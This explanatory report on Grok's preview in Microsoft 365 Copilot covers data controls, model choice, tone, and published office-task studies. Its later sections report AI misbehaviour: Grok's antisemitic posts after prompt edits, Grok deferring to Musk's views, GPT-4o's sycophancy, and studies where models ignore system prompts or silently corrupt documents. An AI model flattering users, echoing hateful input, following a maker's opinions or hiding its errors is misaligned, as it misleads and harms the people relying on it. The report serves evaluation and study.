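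Data location probably played some part, but something else must explain why Microsoft withheld Grok completely. Microsoft may have been cautious about regulation because Grok's output on X has drawn attention from European and British authorities. Or it may have wanted a small first release and started where the legal work was lightest. Both explanations are inferences. Quickenden expects customers in the UK and EU to wait only "a little longer", but he cites no date from Microsoft.

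### One confidential spreadsheet

Suppose an analyst at a Texas manufacturer has an Excel workbook open with the figures for a planned takeover. Fourteen people can open the file, and it is labelled "Confidential". She picks Grok and asks why the forecast margin falls in the third year.

According to Microsoft's privacy documentation, Copilot must stay within her permissions. If the workbook's wage figures come from a payroll file she can't open, Copilot can't fetch that file for her. This protection depends on the firm having set its permissions correctly. If someone once shared the payroll folder with the whole company, Copilot may find it and include its contents in what it sends to Grok.

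Sensitivity labels are part of Purview, Microsoft's set of compliance tools. A label that only marks a file as confidential doesn't stop Copilot from reading it. A label can also encrypt the file and limit what each person may do with it. Copilot can then use the workbook to answer the analyst only if she has the right to copy its contents as well as view them. With viewing rights alone, she can still read the workbook herself.

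The firm may also have a data loss prevention rule, which blocks certain uses of sensitive information. Purview lets an administrator write a rule for Copilot that names particular labels. If the rule names "Confidential", Copilot won't process the contents, so nothing from the workbook reaches Grok. A rule against emailing such files outside the company doesn't stop Copilot from processing them. These controls predate Grok and apply to Copilot in general, so a rule meant to keep takeover files away from SpaceXAI may keep them away from GPT too. A firm that objects only to SpaceXAI can instead leave the takeover team out of the group that has Grok.

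In this example no rule applies, so Copilot assembles the request from her question, the parts of the workbook it selects as relevant, and perhaps an email about raw material prices. If it also searches the web, the search terms go to Bing, which the addendum doesn't cover. A query containing the target company's name could reveal the takeover even if the figures never left Excel. An administrator can turn web search off.

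Copilot then sends the request to Grok. Encryption can protect the text on the way, but the model can only process readable text, so whoever runs Grok's servers handles the takeover figures in readable form. Permissions, labels and rules apply before this step. After it, SpaceXAI's own security and its contract with Microsoft protect the figures.

The workbook keeps its label after Grok answers. But if the analyst pastes the answer into an unlabelled email, the takeover figures may lose the label's protection.

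Microsoft records a Copilot exchange in two places. Purview's audit log records who used Copilot, when they used it, in which app, and which files Copilot drew on. The text of the prompt and reply is stored in a hidden part of the user's mailbox, where the organisation's investigators can search it and its retention rules can delete it. Neither record shows what SpaceXAI has logged.

It is unconfirmed whether the audit log identifies Grok as the model, and the early gaps in Claude's records are a reason to check. An administrator can check in a few minutes by running one harmless request through Grok and another through GPT and comparing the two log entries. If they look the same, the firm won't be able to tell from the log which files have gone to SpaceXAI.

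## Choosing between Auto, GPT, Claude and Grok

Grok is one entry in a menu in Copilot's side pane. Microsoft's *Choose your model when editing with Copilot in PowerPoint* and Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel tips* explain how to use that menu, though both predate Grok's arrival and mention only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. For Word, the fullest description is Office Watch's *Which Copilot Model Should You Use in Word?*, which is also older than the preview. The steps for Grok should be the same:

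1. Open the file while signed in with a work account, then open the Copilot pane.
2. In PowerPoint, check that Copilot is in editing mode. The chat box shows a PowerPoint label when it is.
3. Open the model menu and choose Grok.
4. Type the request and send it.

Word also has Copilot on the small toolbar that appears beside selected text. Office Watch found no model menu there, and requests from that toolbar go to Auto. Someone who wants Grok to rewrite a paragraph should ask in the side pane instead.

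Before Grok was added, Word's menu had more options than the four shown in Quintet's picture. Office Watch lists two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and the faster Sonnet 5, and two settings for GPT-5.6. Quick Response answers at once, while Think Deeper reasons for longer first. Auto had the same two settings and a fully automatic one. The names in Quintet's picture may lead to similar choices, but it's unconfirmed whether Grok has a fast and a slow setting.

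### How long the choice lasts

| Where | Where the menu is | How long a choice lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Word | Under the three dots in the Copilot pane | Unconfirmed |
| Excel | Upper right corner of the Copilot pane | Until the user closes Excel or ends the session |
| PowerPoint | In the chat box, or under Settings | Until the user closes PowerPoint or ends the session |
| Cowork, which doesn't offer Grok | In Cowork's own model picker | On that device, until the user changes it |

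In Excel and PowerPoint, a choice of model applies to every request in a session, and Copilot then returns to its default. Microsoft doesn't define a session, so it's unclear whether starting a new chat in the same workbook ends one. Word probably follows the same rule, but Microsoft's products aren't consistent. When Copilot Chat gained a choice between quick and deeper answers in December 2025, that choice carried over from one chat to the next.

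A user who picks Grok on Monday and reopens the workbook on Tuesday will find the model reset to Auto. It helps to check the model menu before any request where the choice matters, especially since the October redesign may have moved the menu.

A reply may not show which model wrote it. In Cowork, a badge names the model that produced each response. Microsoft's instructions for Excel and PowerPoint don't describe a badge, and Office Watch complains that people who use Auto in Word can't tell which model answered. Asking the model is unreliable, because language models often get their own name and version wrong.

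### What Auto does

Microsoft has published very little about how Auto works in the Office apps. In an earlier post about Excel, when the choice was between GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, Microsoft wrote that Copilot "will attempt to choose the best model for you". It says Auto in Cowork picks the model best suited to the task. Microsoft does not explain in either statement how Copilot weighs quality against speed or cost.

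Other Microsoft products give some idea of how Auto might choose a model. When GPT-5 reached Copilot Chat, Microsoft said that routine questions went to a fast model and complex ones to a model that reasons for longer. Both models came from OpenAI, so the system selected the amount of reasoning, not the supplier.

GitHub's *Getting more from each token* describes a more elaborate Auto for GitHub Copilot. One part tracks each model's availability, load, speed, error rate and cost. Another, called HyDRA, estimates how much reasoning a task needs, how complex the code is and how many tools the model will need. Auto in Word may work similarly, but GitHub Copilot is a separate product and HyDRA assesses programming tasks.

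Office Watch suspects that Auto favours models that are faster and cheaper for Microsoft. Its only evidence is Microsoft's financial interest, but Microsoft's use of its own models makes the suspicion more plausible. Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* announced that one of these models was already handling requests in Excel. User feedback put it "on par with GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks", and it costs less to run. The Decoder's *Copilot goes cheap as Microsoft phases out OpenAI and Anthropic models*, citing Bloomberg, reported that Microsoft's models were handling tens of thousands of requests a week in Excel and Outlook, a small fraction of the total. Quintet's picture of the model menu doesn't list them, so Auto may sometimes use a model that users can't select.

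Microsoft hasn't stated whether Auto can select Grok, but its rules for other suppliers suggest that Auto could. According to Microsoft's overview of AI subprocessors, once an administrator has enabled a supplier, Copilot might use that supplier's models in any supported feature. Microsoft also explains that in Europe, the setting for Claude allows Copilot to use Claude by default in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, not only when someone picks it.

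Auto probably leaves Grok out for now, because Microsoft advises customers to use preview models only for testing and evaluation, and sending everyday Auto requests to Grok would go against that advice. Still, telling employees to stay on Auto may not be enough to keep their files from SpaceXAI. It is safer to leave those employees out of the group that has Grok.

### When a model is unavailable

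Microsoft warns that preview models may be interrupted or unavailable. It hasn't documented what Copilot does if Grok fails during a request in Word. Copilot might show an error, or it might pass the request to another model.

Microsoft's other products handle unavailability in different ways. Copilot Chat notifies users without a paid licence when the service isn't available, while GitHub's Auto considers a model's current condition before choosing it. Switching to another model would be convenient for someone on Auto, but an error would be better for someone who picked Grok, because a silent switch would make another model's work look like Grok's.

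Microsoft's overview of AI models mentions performance, response quality and cost. When Microsoft added OpenAI as a subprocessor in July, it cited flexibility and quicker access to new models. Windows Central's *Grok is now in Microsoft Copilot* claims that extra suppliers protect against outages, but Microsoft doesn't repeat that claim in either explanation, and its overview of subprocessors doesn't mention outages.

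The claim is still reasonable. buckleyPLANET describes Claude as struggling to meet demand, and a spare supplier would help if Copilot can switch to one. But it would help only when the model fails, not when Microsoft's own services do. *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a Microsoft 365 outage in November took down Outlook and Teams around the world.

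### Which version of Grok the menu runs

Microsoft hasn't disclosed which version of Grok the preview uses, although it has often identified model versions elsewhere. It named Grok 4.1 Fast when it added Grok to Copilot Studio, and Word's menu showed version numbers for Claude and GPT.

Judging by the release dates, the first users most likely had Grok 4.6 or an older model, and since October they may have had 4.7. Grok 4.8 is the least likely of the three because it was still unreleased on 10 November.

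Microsoft could also change the version without users noticing. In *Understanding foundation model changes in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (tannerbriggs, 2025), Microsoft says that it regularly updates the models under Copilot and that customers don't need to change anything when it does.

The version matters because a change in training can alter how thoroughly a model works. Quintet reports that when Musk postponed Grok 4.7, he said it wasn't yet rigorous enough in checking its work. He suspected that the company had penalised long responses too heavily in training. SpaceXAI may have corrected this before the October release, but a user building a budget would want to know which version is checking it.

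Even a test of the right version wouldn't show how well Grok works in Copilot. A tester who uses Grok directly chooses the instructions, the source material and how long the model may reason. In Word, Copilot controls most of this, and the model must also operate Word's editing commands. These differences can matter a lot. Microsoft's own model, for example, was already good at programming, but Microsoft trained it further in an Excel environment to teach it the tools and the usual ways of working in spreadsheets. Microsoft hasn't said whether Grok had similar preparation.

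### How the models compare

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, ranked Grok 4.6 roughly third at its launch in August, according to buckleyPLANET, which cites VentureBeat. The VentureBeat story put Grok 4.6 level with GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models that OpenAI released in July.

However, the Copilot menu may not offer the same two models. Office Watch points out that Copilot's labels for GPT don't match OpenAI's names, so "Think Deeper" may not mean Sol. The ranking is also about four months old, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since.

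GitHub tested Grok 4.6 before adding it to GitHub Copilot. It reports strong results on command-line programming tasks, especially long ones that need sustained reasoning and tool use. GitHub published no scores or comparison with GPT or Claude, and it sells access to the model, so its report is weaker evidence than an independent ranking. Windows Central credits Grok with "multi-step logic and mathematical prowess" but cites no test.

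On 10 November, Musk said that Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). He predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months. His admission is more credible than a boast would be, because he has an interest in promoting Grok. But the comparison may not apply to either model in Copilot, because Grok 4.8 wasn't out yet and the Claude model that Office Watch found in Word was the older Opus 4.8.

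In July, Microsoft decided to prefer GPT-5.6. IDM noted at the time that Microsoft hadn't said whether Claude would remain the default in Excel and PowerPoint. It was also unclear how the preference would affect the model picker in Copilot Chat.

Microsoft has since put more effort into its own models. Microsoft AI is extending the approach it used in Excel to PowerPoint, Outlook and Copilot Chat, and Constantin reports that Microsoft launched a new group of models in November, led by MAI Code 2. It's unconfirmed whether GPT-5.6 is still the preferred model in December. Microsoft has never named Grok as a default or preferred model in Copilot.

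None of these sources compares Grok with GPT and Claude on documents, spreadsheets or slides inside Copilot. An organisation that needs one will have to run its own tests.

### Rewriting a contract summary in Word

A facilities manager wants a plainer version of a lawyer's one-page summary of a cleaning contract for the people who run each site. The job looks easy, which favours Auto. Office Watch says any general model gives much the same answer on simple tasks.

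Rewriting a summary to read more smoothly makes it worse if the rewrite drops an exception. For example, the summary might state that either side may end the contract on 60 days' notice, except in the first year. Office Watch recommends choosing a model by how hard the thinking is, not how long the text is. It suggests Claude Sonnet for everyday writing and Claude Opus for careful reasoning. These are an experienced reviewer's opinions, not backed by published test scores.

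Auto is good enough if the simplified version is only background reading. If site managers will act on it, Claude Opus or GPT with Think Deeper is the better first choice, and someone should still check the result against the contract. Grok may work just as well. Its August ranking gives no reason to expect bad prose, but nobody has published a test of whether it preserves legal conditions when simplifying a document in Word.

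### Building a three-scenario budget in Excel

A charity expects an income of about $4 million next year. Its finance officer wants to see what happens if income falls by 5%, rises by 3% or rises by 8%. Variable costs are 55% of income, and fixed costs are $1.5 million.

| Scenario | Income | Variable costs | Fixed costs | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (−5%) | $3,800,000 | $2,090,000 | $1,500,000 | $210,000 |
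| Expected (+3%) | $4,120,000 | $2,266,000 | $1,500,000 | $354,000 |
| High (+8%) | $4,320,000 | $2,376,000 | $1,500,000 | $444,000 |

Any model in the menu should manage this arithmetic. Building a workbook that stays correct when the assumptions change is harder. Fixed costs should be in one cell that all three scenarios refer to. If Copilot instead types $1,500,000 into each scenario, the workbook looks right at first. But if the rent rises by $100,000 and the finance officer updates the fixed costs in the assumptions, the low scenario will still show a surplus of $210,000 instead of $110,000.

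Published advice for this kind of work is divided. Office Watch's *Which Copilot Model Should You Use in Excel?* recommends GPT-5.6 for complicated formulas, while the site's general Excel advice recommends Claude Opus for designing a workbook or finding inconsistencies, and a scenario budget involves both kinds of task. Smith (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Upgrades Deepen Productivity, Industry App Integrations*, associates GPT-5.6 with deep analysis in Excel but also lists spreadsheet analysis as a use of Claude Sonnet 5.

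Auto is a weaker choice for a linked scenario budget than for the contract summary, because it may send the request to Microsoft's cheaper model. That model's good results were on the most common tasks, which may not include this kind of budget. Selecting a specific GPT or Claude model avoids that uncertainty.

GitHub's report supports using Grok in Excel more than in Word, because Copilot builds a workbook through a long series of commands and GitHub found Grok 4.6 particularly good at long tasks that involve tools. However, those were programming tasks, and Musk's complaint about checking applies directly to this work if choosing Grok in the menu now runs 4.7 and the fault remains. Grok is worth trying on a copy of the budget, but there's no evidence yet for choosing it first.

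Microsoft says Copilot edits the workbook directly. The finance officer can turn autosave off to experiment without saving the results. If it is on, they can still undo the changes or go back to an earlier version of the file.

### Turning a report into slides

A consultant turning a 20-page report into ten slides for a client has to both shorten text and design pages. Office Watch considers Claude better at drafting and analysing text and ChatGPT better at images and graphics. Microsoft's preference doesn't settle which model to choose, since it changed from Claude to GPT-5.6 within two months.

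Auto is a sensible choice for a first draft, because the consultant will rewrite much of it anyway. Office Watch's *Which Copilot Model Should You Use in PowerPoint?* suggests considering another model for a full deck or a client presentation. Microsoft also suggests comparing the results of different models on the same prompt. Claude is a reasonable place to start for a report with a difficult argument, and GPT is a reasonable place to start if charts and pictures matter most.

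Less is known about Grok in PowerPoint than in Word or Excel. The August ranking and GitHub's tests don't show whether it can follow a company's template or judge how much text fits on a slide. It's also unconfirmed whether Copilot lets Grok see an image of the finished slide. A model that works only from a description can easily miss a heading that overlaps a picture.

The session rule can cause trouble on a job that takes several days. If the consultant makes five slides with Grok, closes PowerPoint and returns the next morning, Copilot will use Auto for the other five unless the consultant picks Grok again. The two halves of the deck may then differ in style for no obvious reason.

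Microsoft released Office in Copilot in November, which lets people work on presentations inside Copilot. Grok's availability there is unconfirmed, so for now the PowerPoint app is the safer place to look for it.

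## What keeps Grok's replies professional

Grok is known for its jokes and provocations on X, so a firm that offers it in Word may wonder whether one could end up in a letter to a client. Microsoft's system prompts probably prevent this for most office requests, but research suggests that a model won't follow system prompts every time. Two news sites wrote in September that it won't happen because of these prompts, though Microsoft isn't known to have promised this.

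### The source of the claim

On 14 September, Windows Central told readers not to expect the "witty or irreverent tone" for which Grok is known on X. It said the replies would still be professional because "Subprocessors sit under Microsoft's system prompts and enterprise guardrails". The article doesn't attribute this explanation to Microsoft. It quotes Microsoft's post only once, for the promise of "the trusted Copilot experience", which could include tone but doesn't mention it.

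On the same day, the summary of *Microsoft Copilot Brings Grok Into the Fold* (Anderson, 2026), an article on MSFT Unboxed, said Microsoft "stresses" that guardrails and system prompts will remove Grok's irreverence. The summary doesn't quote Microsoft saying this. Its wording is close to Windows Central's, so a journalist's explanation may have been retold as a company statement.

Four other accounts of Microsoft's announcement, by Quintet, The News International, Quickenden and Shintaku, don't mention tone or system prompts. They may have omitted some details, but a promise to keep Grok's replies professional would have been an obvious thing to report. The claim is best treated as Windows Central's inference.

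The inference is reasonable because Microsoft operates Copilot and can therefore set Grok's instructions in Word. Subprocessor status doesn't support the inference, since it concerns how data is handled.

Microsoft hasn't published the system prompt it uses with Grok, and it hasn't confirmed whether Copilot gives every model the same instructions or adapts them to each one. A prompt that Microsoft's engineers tuned on GPT may produce a different tone in a model with different training.

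### What Microsoft says about its checks

Quintet quotes a general statement from Microsoft that its models go through "testing, safety validation and Responsible AI reviews" before customers get them. Responsible AI is Microsoft's name for its internal rules on building and releasing AI, which rest on six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. A sarcastic budget summary wouldn't clearly breach any of these principles. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) says the company rewrote its Responsible AI standard this year and strengthened its reviews before release.

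Microsoft's treatment of an earlier Grok model suggests that these reviews can change a release. In August 2025, *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025), citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft had limited Grok 4 to selected customers of its cloud service for developers. Its red team, the staff who try to make a model misbehave before customers use it, had reported "ugly" safety findings. Microsoft later opened the model to more customers. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft and xAI Bring Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry* reports that Microsoft and xAI had spent the previous month on responsible AI evaluations.

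Microsoft has held Grok back before, but it did so over safety concerns about an older model, so the episode is not evidence of how Grok sounds in Word today.

### Where a chatbot's tone comes from

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, including legal opinions, stand-up routines and arguments between strangers, so it can write in any of these styles. Further training rewards some replies over others, which gives the model a default tone. When SpaceXAI introduced Grok in November 2023, it advertised "a bit of wit" and "a rebellious streak".

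An accident at OpenAI in April 2025 shows how much training affects a model's tone. A training update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flatter users excessively. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it first changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the problem, and then went back to the earlier model. The new prompt quickly softened the tone that training had produced, but OpenAI didn't consider that enough.

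An operator uses the system prompt to choose among the styles a model can produce. An instruction such as "write concisely for a business reader" makes that style more likely, but the model can still write in other ways, and the instruction provides no check on the finished reply.

The user's request also affects tone, often more directly. If someone asks for a limerick about the photocopier, a sensible system prompt allows it. Microsoft tells its own employees that Copilot's guardrails "aren't here to cramp your style" and exist to keep out content unsuitable for work. One of the sample requests in that advice asks for "playful references and analogies". Copilot as a whole therefore doesn't require formality, and a firm shouldn't expect Grok to refuse when an employee asks for a joke.

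The last influence is the other text in the model's context, because models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given. On X, that text may be an argument full of insults, while in Word it is usually a report or an email. Grok should therefore sound calmer in Word even without instructions from Microsoft. But if Copilot retrieves a bitter exchange with a supplier, some of the bitterness could carry over into the draft.

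In this invented example, a sales manager asks for a two-sentence summary of third-quarter sales. Sales in the North rose from $1.20 million to $1.32 million, and sales in the South fell from $900,000 to $810,000. The model, the request and the figures are the same in both rows, and only the system prompt differs.

| Invented system prompt | Invented reply |
|---|---|
| "You are a witty assistant. Be blunt and make the reader laugh." | "Sales crept up 1.4% to $2.13 million, so put the champagne back in the fridge. The North grew 10% while the South shrank 10% and hoped nobody would open the spreadsheet." |
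| "You are an assistant for business documents. Be clear, neutral and concise." | "Third-quarter sales rose 1.4% to $2.13 million. Growth of 10% in the North outweighed a 10% decline in the South." |

Both replies are correct, but the second is the only one the manager could send to the head of the southern office. Neither prompt mentions sales, regions or champagne. The operator sets a general tone, and the model applies it to each request.

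### The instructions behind Grok on X

SpaceXAI has published some of Grok's system prompts, which is unusual in the industry. It began doing so after Grok brought up a conspiracy theory about South Africa in replies on X in May 2025. According to SpaceWar, the company blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had directed Grok to give a specific response. It promised to make the prompts public, change how it reviewed them and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

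The files it put on GitHub that month covered Grok's own products, including the bot that answers posts on X. The bot's instructions were to be extremely sceptical, and they included the line "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." For a button that explains posts, Grok's instructions were to provide "truthful and based insights" and to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary while remaining objective. "Based" is internet slang that praises someone for saying what they think, regardless of what others think of it.

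These prompts account for part of the difference between Grok on X and Grok in another company's product. When someone asks the bot on X about a newspaper story, its operator has already told it to distrust the newspaper. A company that rents the model to summarise invoices writes its own instructions and has no reason to include that one. Both products use a model trained by SpaceXAI, so a dry or combative habit from training could still appear in the invoice summaries.

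The published files show how SpaceXAI instructed Grok in its own products in 2025. They don't describe Copilot, and both the prompts and the models have changed since then. SpaceXAI hasn't said whether it adds its own instructions when Microsoft sends Grok a request from Word.

### How a few lines changed Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, including praise of Hitler. As buckleyPLANET recounts, the company deleted posts, temporarily disabled the bot and revised its system prompts.

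SpaceXAI explained the fault in posts on X on 12 July. It said it had updated the software that prepares requests for the bot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update mistakenly brought back old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. The company stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

Its engineers then tested the bot with different parts of its instructions removed to find the lines responsible. They identified three instructions: to "tell it like it is" and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct; to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in the reply; and to answer "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

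According to SpaceXAI, these lines led Grok in some cases to set aside its core values to give an engaging answer. The instruction to reflect a post's tone also made it echo users' earlier hateful remarks in the thread. A careful operator might have questioned the first line, but the other two would look harmless in a marketing team's brief. They did damage because Grok followed them while reading threads that contained hateful remarks.

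The company had reason to prefer this explanation, since a faulty update is easier to fix and less embarrassing than a fault in training. On 6 July, SpaceXAI had also added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated, and it removed the line on 8 July. Many press accounts connect the posts with this change, while SpaceXAI blames the older lines. Training must also have played some part, because instructions can only draw out what a model is already able and inclined to write.

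Even so, if SpaceXAI's account is broadly right, a few sentences of instructions changed the public behaviour of a major AI product overnight, without any retraining. This supports Windows Central's reasoning, since Microsoft's instructions should also make Grok sound quite unlike the bot on X. But a careless edit to those instructions could undo the effect just as quickly.

Publishing the prompts didn't prevent the incident, which came less than two months after SpaceXAI had promised openness, better review and constant monitoring. The company blamed old lines that an update had revived, so someone reading the current published prompt wouldn't necessarily have seen them.

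Copilot's customers have less information because they can't see Microsoft's prompt. If Grok's replies become chattier, a customer can't tell whether SpaceXAI changed the model or Microsoft changed the instructions. However, Copilot has an advantage over X in that its users normally see a draft before anyone else does, whereas the bot on X publishes its replies directly.

### How reliably models follow system prompts

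Researchers have tested this mostly by giving models a system prompt and a user request that conflict. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li, Mu and colleagues (2025) used conflicts where a program can check which instruction the model followed, such as a system prompt that requires one language and a user who asks for another. The six models they tested usually followed such instructions when nothing contradicted them. When the instructions conflicted, even the best model followed the system prompt in fewer than half of the cases.

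Zhang, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness with a broader test, *IHEval*. It has 3,538 examples in nine tasks, some of which put the competing instruction in material the model retrieves with a tool rather than in the user's message. Every model did markedly worse when instructions conflicted, and the best model with openly available weights resolved the conflicts correctly 48% of the time.

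In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu, Lavery and colleagues (2025) built more realistic tests from the rules in system prompts that people had written for real chatbots in two public collections, OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat. Models often overlooked a relevant rule or followed a user's request that conflicted with it. In a separate stress test, the models became less reliable as the researchers added rules to one prompt. Training on realistic examples helped considerably, and newer reasoning models did better on some tests but not all. The researchers concluded that existing methods still couldn't ensure that a model follows its system prompt.

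The stress test is particularly relevant to Copilot because any rule about tone in Microsoft's instructions is probably one among many, alongside rules for editing documents and using retrieved files.

Models have improved since then. At OpenAI, Guo, Ceron Uribe, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a set of training exercises called *IH-Challenge* to teach models which instructions take priority. Further training on these exercises raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. Some of the benchmarks used attacks written by people. The gain shows that obedience to a system prompt depends on training, so it can differ between suppliers. None of these studies tested Grok 4.6 or 4.7, and a good score for an OpenAI model doesn't mean that they would score well too.

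Chatbots can also drift from their instructions during long conversations. Li, Liu, Bashkansky and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* by giving two chatbots different system prompts, letting them talk to each other, and checking during the conversation whether each still followed its original instructions. Both models they reported on, LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, drifted significantly within eight rounds. Those models are very old, and current ones hold to their instructions for much longer. But if someone spends an afternoon revising a report with Grok, a casual remark of their own could influence the later replies.

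These failure rates would greatly overstate how often Grok is likely to be rude in Word. The researchers deliberately created conflicts, while a person who asks for a shorter summary usually wants a professional one, so the system prompt, the request and the document all favour the same tone. A lapse is more likely when these conflict, as when an employee asks Grok to "make this less boring" or "be brutally honest" about a colleague's draft.

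Rare lapses can still add up. If, for illustration, one reply in 1,000 had an unsuitable tone, a firm where 500 people each made ten requests a day would get five such replies a day. Most would be easy to spot and delete, but one in the middle of a 40-page document would do more harm if nobody reread the document before sending it.

### What a professional tone doesn't guarantee

A polite reply can still be wrong. In the invented sales example, a model might add that the South's decline "reflected seasonal demand", although the figures don't give a cause. That sounds like an ordinary sentence in a quarterly report, so a busy manager may not question it. A joke about champagne is easier to notice. buckleyPLANET notes that fact-checking experts have warned since early 2025 that Grok's public answers can sound confident when they are wrong. A prompt that asks for a businesslike tone could make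 such errors harder to spot.

Microsoft's account of how it safeguards its AI services lists "metaprompt engineering" (a metaprompt is a system prompt), along with retrieving relevant documents and detecting abuse. The stated purpose is to reduce invented statements and tie answers to sources. This is the closest Microsoft's general documentation comes to Windows Central's claim, but it concerns factual accuracy, not tone.

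Political slant is also separate from tone. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions about contested subjects. SpaceXAI confirmed this and explained that, when asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that it had none of its own and looked for what its maker or Musk had said. The resulting answers could still be entirely courteous. SpaceXAI changed the prompts to stop this, and the fault may never have affected Copilot, where Grok may not be able to search X at all. But a firm that uses Grok to draft a briefing on immigration or energy policy should check which facts and sources the draft relies on, since it can't judge those from a neutral style.

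A polite tone does not make a product safe. buckleyPLANET describes how, from late 2025, people used Grok's image tools to make sexualised fake pictures of real people, including minors, without their consent. The British regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. A tool can produce such a picture with a polite caption, so safety depends on whether the product has the capability and whether something prevents its misuse.

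Microsoft documents a filter for harmful content that works separately from the system prompt. A post on Shintaku's blog, *INFO* (kurtsh, 2025), quotes Microsoft's explanation that the filter is part of Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models. Software separate from the model checks both the user's request and the model's reply for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and can block either. Microsoft also documents checks for copyrighted text and for attempts to override Copilot's instructions. Because such a filter examines the reply after the model has written it, it doesn't depend on the model following instructions, as a system prompt does.

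Microsoft hasn't said whether the same filter checks what Grok writes in Word in this preview. Its description covers a service for OpenAI's models, and Grok comes from another supplier. Microsoft can filter Grok, though. When it offered Grok 4 to developers, its Azure AI Content Safety service was on by default, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports. It would be surprising if Microsoft gave office workers less protection than developers.

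The table applies these distinctions to the invented sales summary.

| Problem | What it might look like | What Microsoft documents |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | A joke at the southern office's expense | No specific control for Grok |
| Accuracy | An invented reason for the South's decline | System prompts and document retrieval meant to reduce invented statements |
| Political slant | One party's view of a tax rise, presented as the cause | Fairness as a general principle; no published results for Grok |
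| Harmful content | An insult to an ethnic group among the customers | A content filter for OpenAI's models on Azure; unconfirmed for Grok in Word |

The joke would probably pass the content filter, since mild sarcasm about a sales office isn't hateful, violent or sexual. The user is then the last check on tone and has to take the joke out of the summary. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Word, Excel, and PowerPoint Agents* describes a separate Copilot feature that lets people rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and report offensive content to Microsoft. People can also rate Copilot's editing in the Office apps. A thumbs-down may help Microsoft improve its instructions.

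## Testing Grok on real work

To decide whether to keep Grok on, an organisation can give the same tasks to Grok and to the model it uses now, then have people judge the results without knowing which model produced each one. It can learn from published research which mistakes to look for, but that research can't replace the test because it covers older versions of Grok outside Copilot.

### What studies of office tasks have found

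Microsoft researchers published two studies in 2026 that included Grok, with very different results. *Mind the Gap* (Lv, Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 200 practical Word, Excel and PowerPoint tasks from China's national computer exam. Software marked the finished files against 7,118 detailed criteria. With one attempt per task, Claude Opus 4.7 earned 36.6% of the points, GPT-5.5 36.2% and Grok 4.1 Fast 2.8%.

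Grok's score is a poor guide to how it works in Word today. Each model had to write a program to edit the file, with no chance to run it and fix mistakes, and only 2.2% of Grok's programs ran without an error. Grok 4.1 Fast is also older than the version that Copilot probably uses. GPT-5.5 did much better, scoring 68.8%, when it worked as an agent that could run its program, correct it and use more tools, but the researchers didn't test Grok that way. On 23 of the 200 tasks, the GPT agent did worse than GPT-5.5 had done in one attempt, sometimes because its further attempts damaged a document that had been working.

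Grok was closer to its competitors in a test of text editing. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on reversible edits, such as splitting an accounting ledger into files by category and then merging them again. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference in content is damage. Grok 4 scored 91.7 out of 100 after two edits and 59.3 after 20. Its score after 20 edits ranked eighth, behind Claude 4.6 Opus at 73.1 and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 80.9.

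The errors were few but severe, and the models did not flag them. The researchers used plain text files and nobody corrected mistakes between edits, so a careful Word user should lose less. Short tests were also misleading. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after two edits, but Kimi was 16 points ahead after 20.

Formatting is harder to get right when the user leaves details unstated. *WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems, not including Grok, on 280 formatting changes to Word documents, and counted a task as passed only if every required change was right. The best system, which used Claude Opus 4.6, passed 62.9% when the instruction listed each change and 40.7% when it had to work out the changes from the rest of the document. People doing the same tasks in Word passed 50.0% and 34.0%. When the instruction pointed to an example to copy, the best system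 passed 77.1%. An instruction such as "Make this table match the one on page 3" may therefore work better than a long list of settings, although not every system did better with an example.

People still do better work than AI models on longer jobs. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Baidu, covers 100 office tasks that take a person 2.32 hours on average. Human workers scored 27.79 and the best model scored 17.91, with points deducted for damage someone would have to repair. Every model was faster and cheaper than the workers. Grok wasn't in this study either.

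None of the known accounts of the preview's first three months reports results from its users, who would be the best source. buckleyPLANET writes that Grok "has gotten a lot better, fast", but cites new releases and a general ranking, not a trial in Word.

### Setting up the comparison

Forty tasks are enough for a useful first test.

1. Collect 40 requests that staff have really made, in roughly the proportions in which they use Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Include some that need several rounds of editing. Leave out files with personal data unless Microsoft has confirmed that the preview allows it.
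2. For each task, write down what a good result must contain and which errors would be serious. Do this before running anything.
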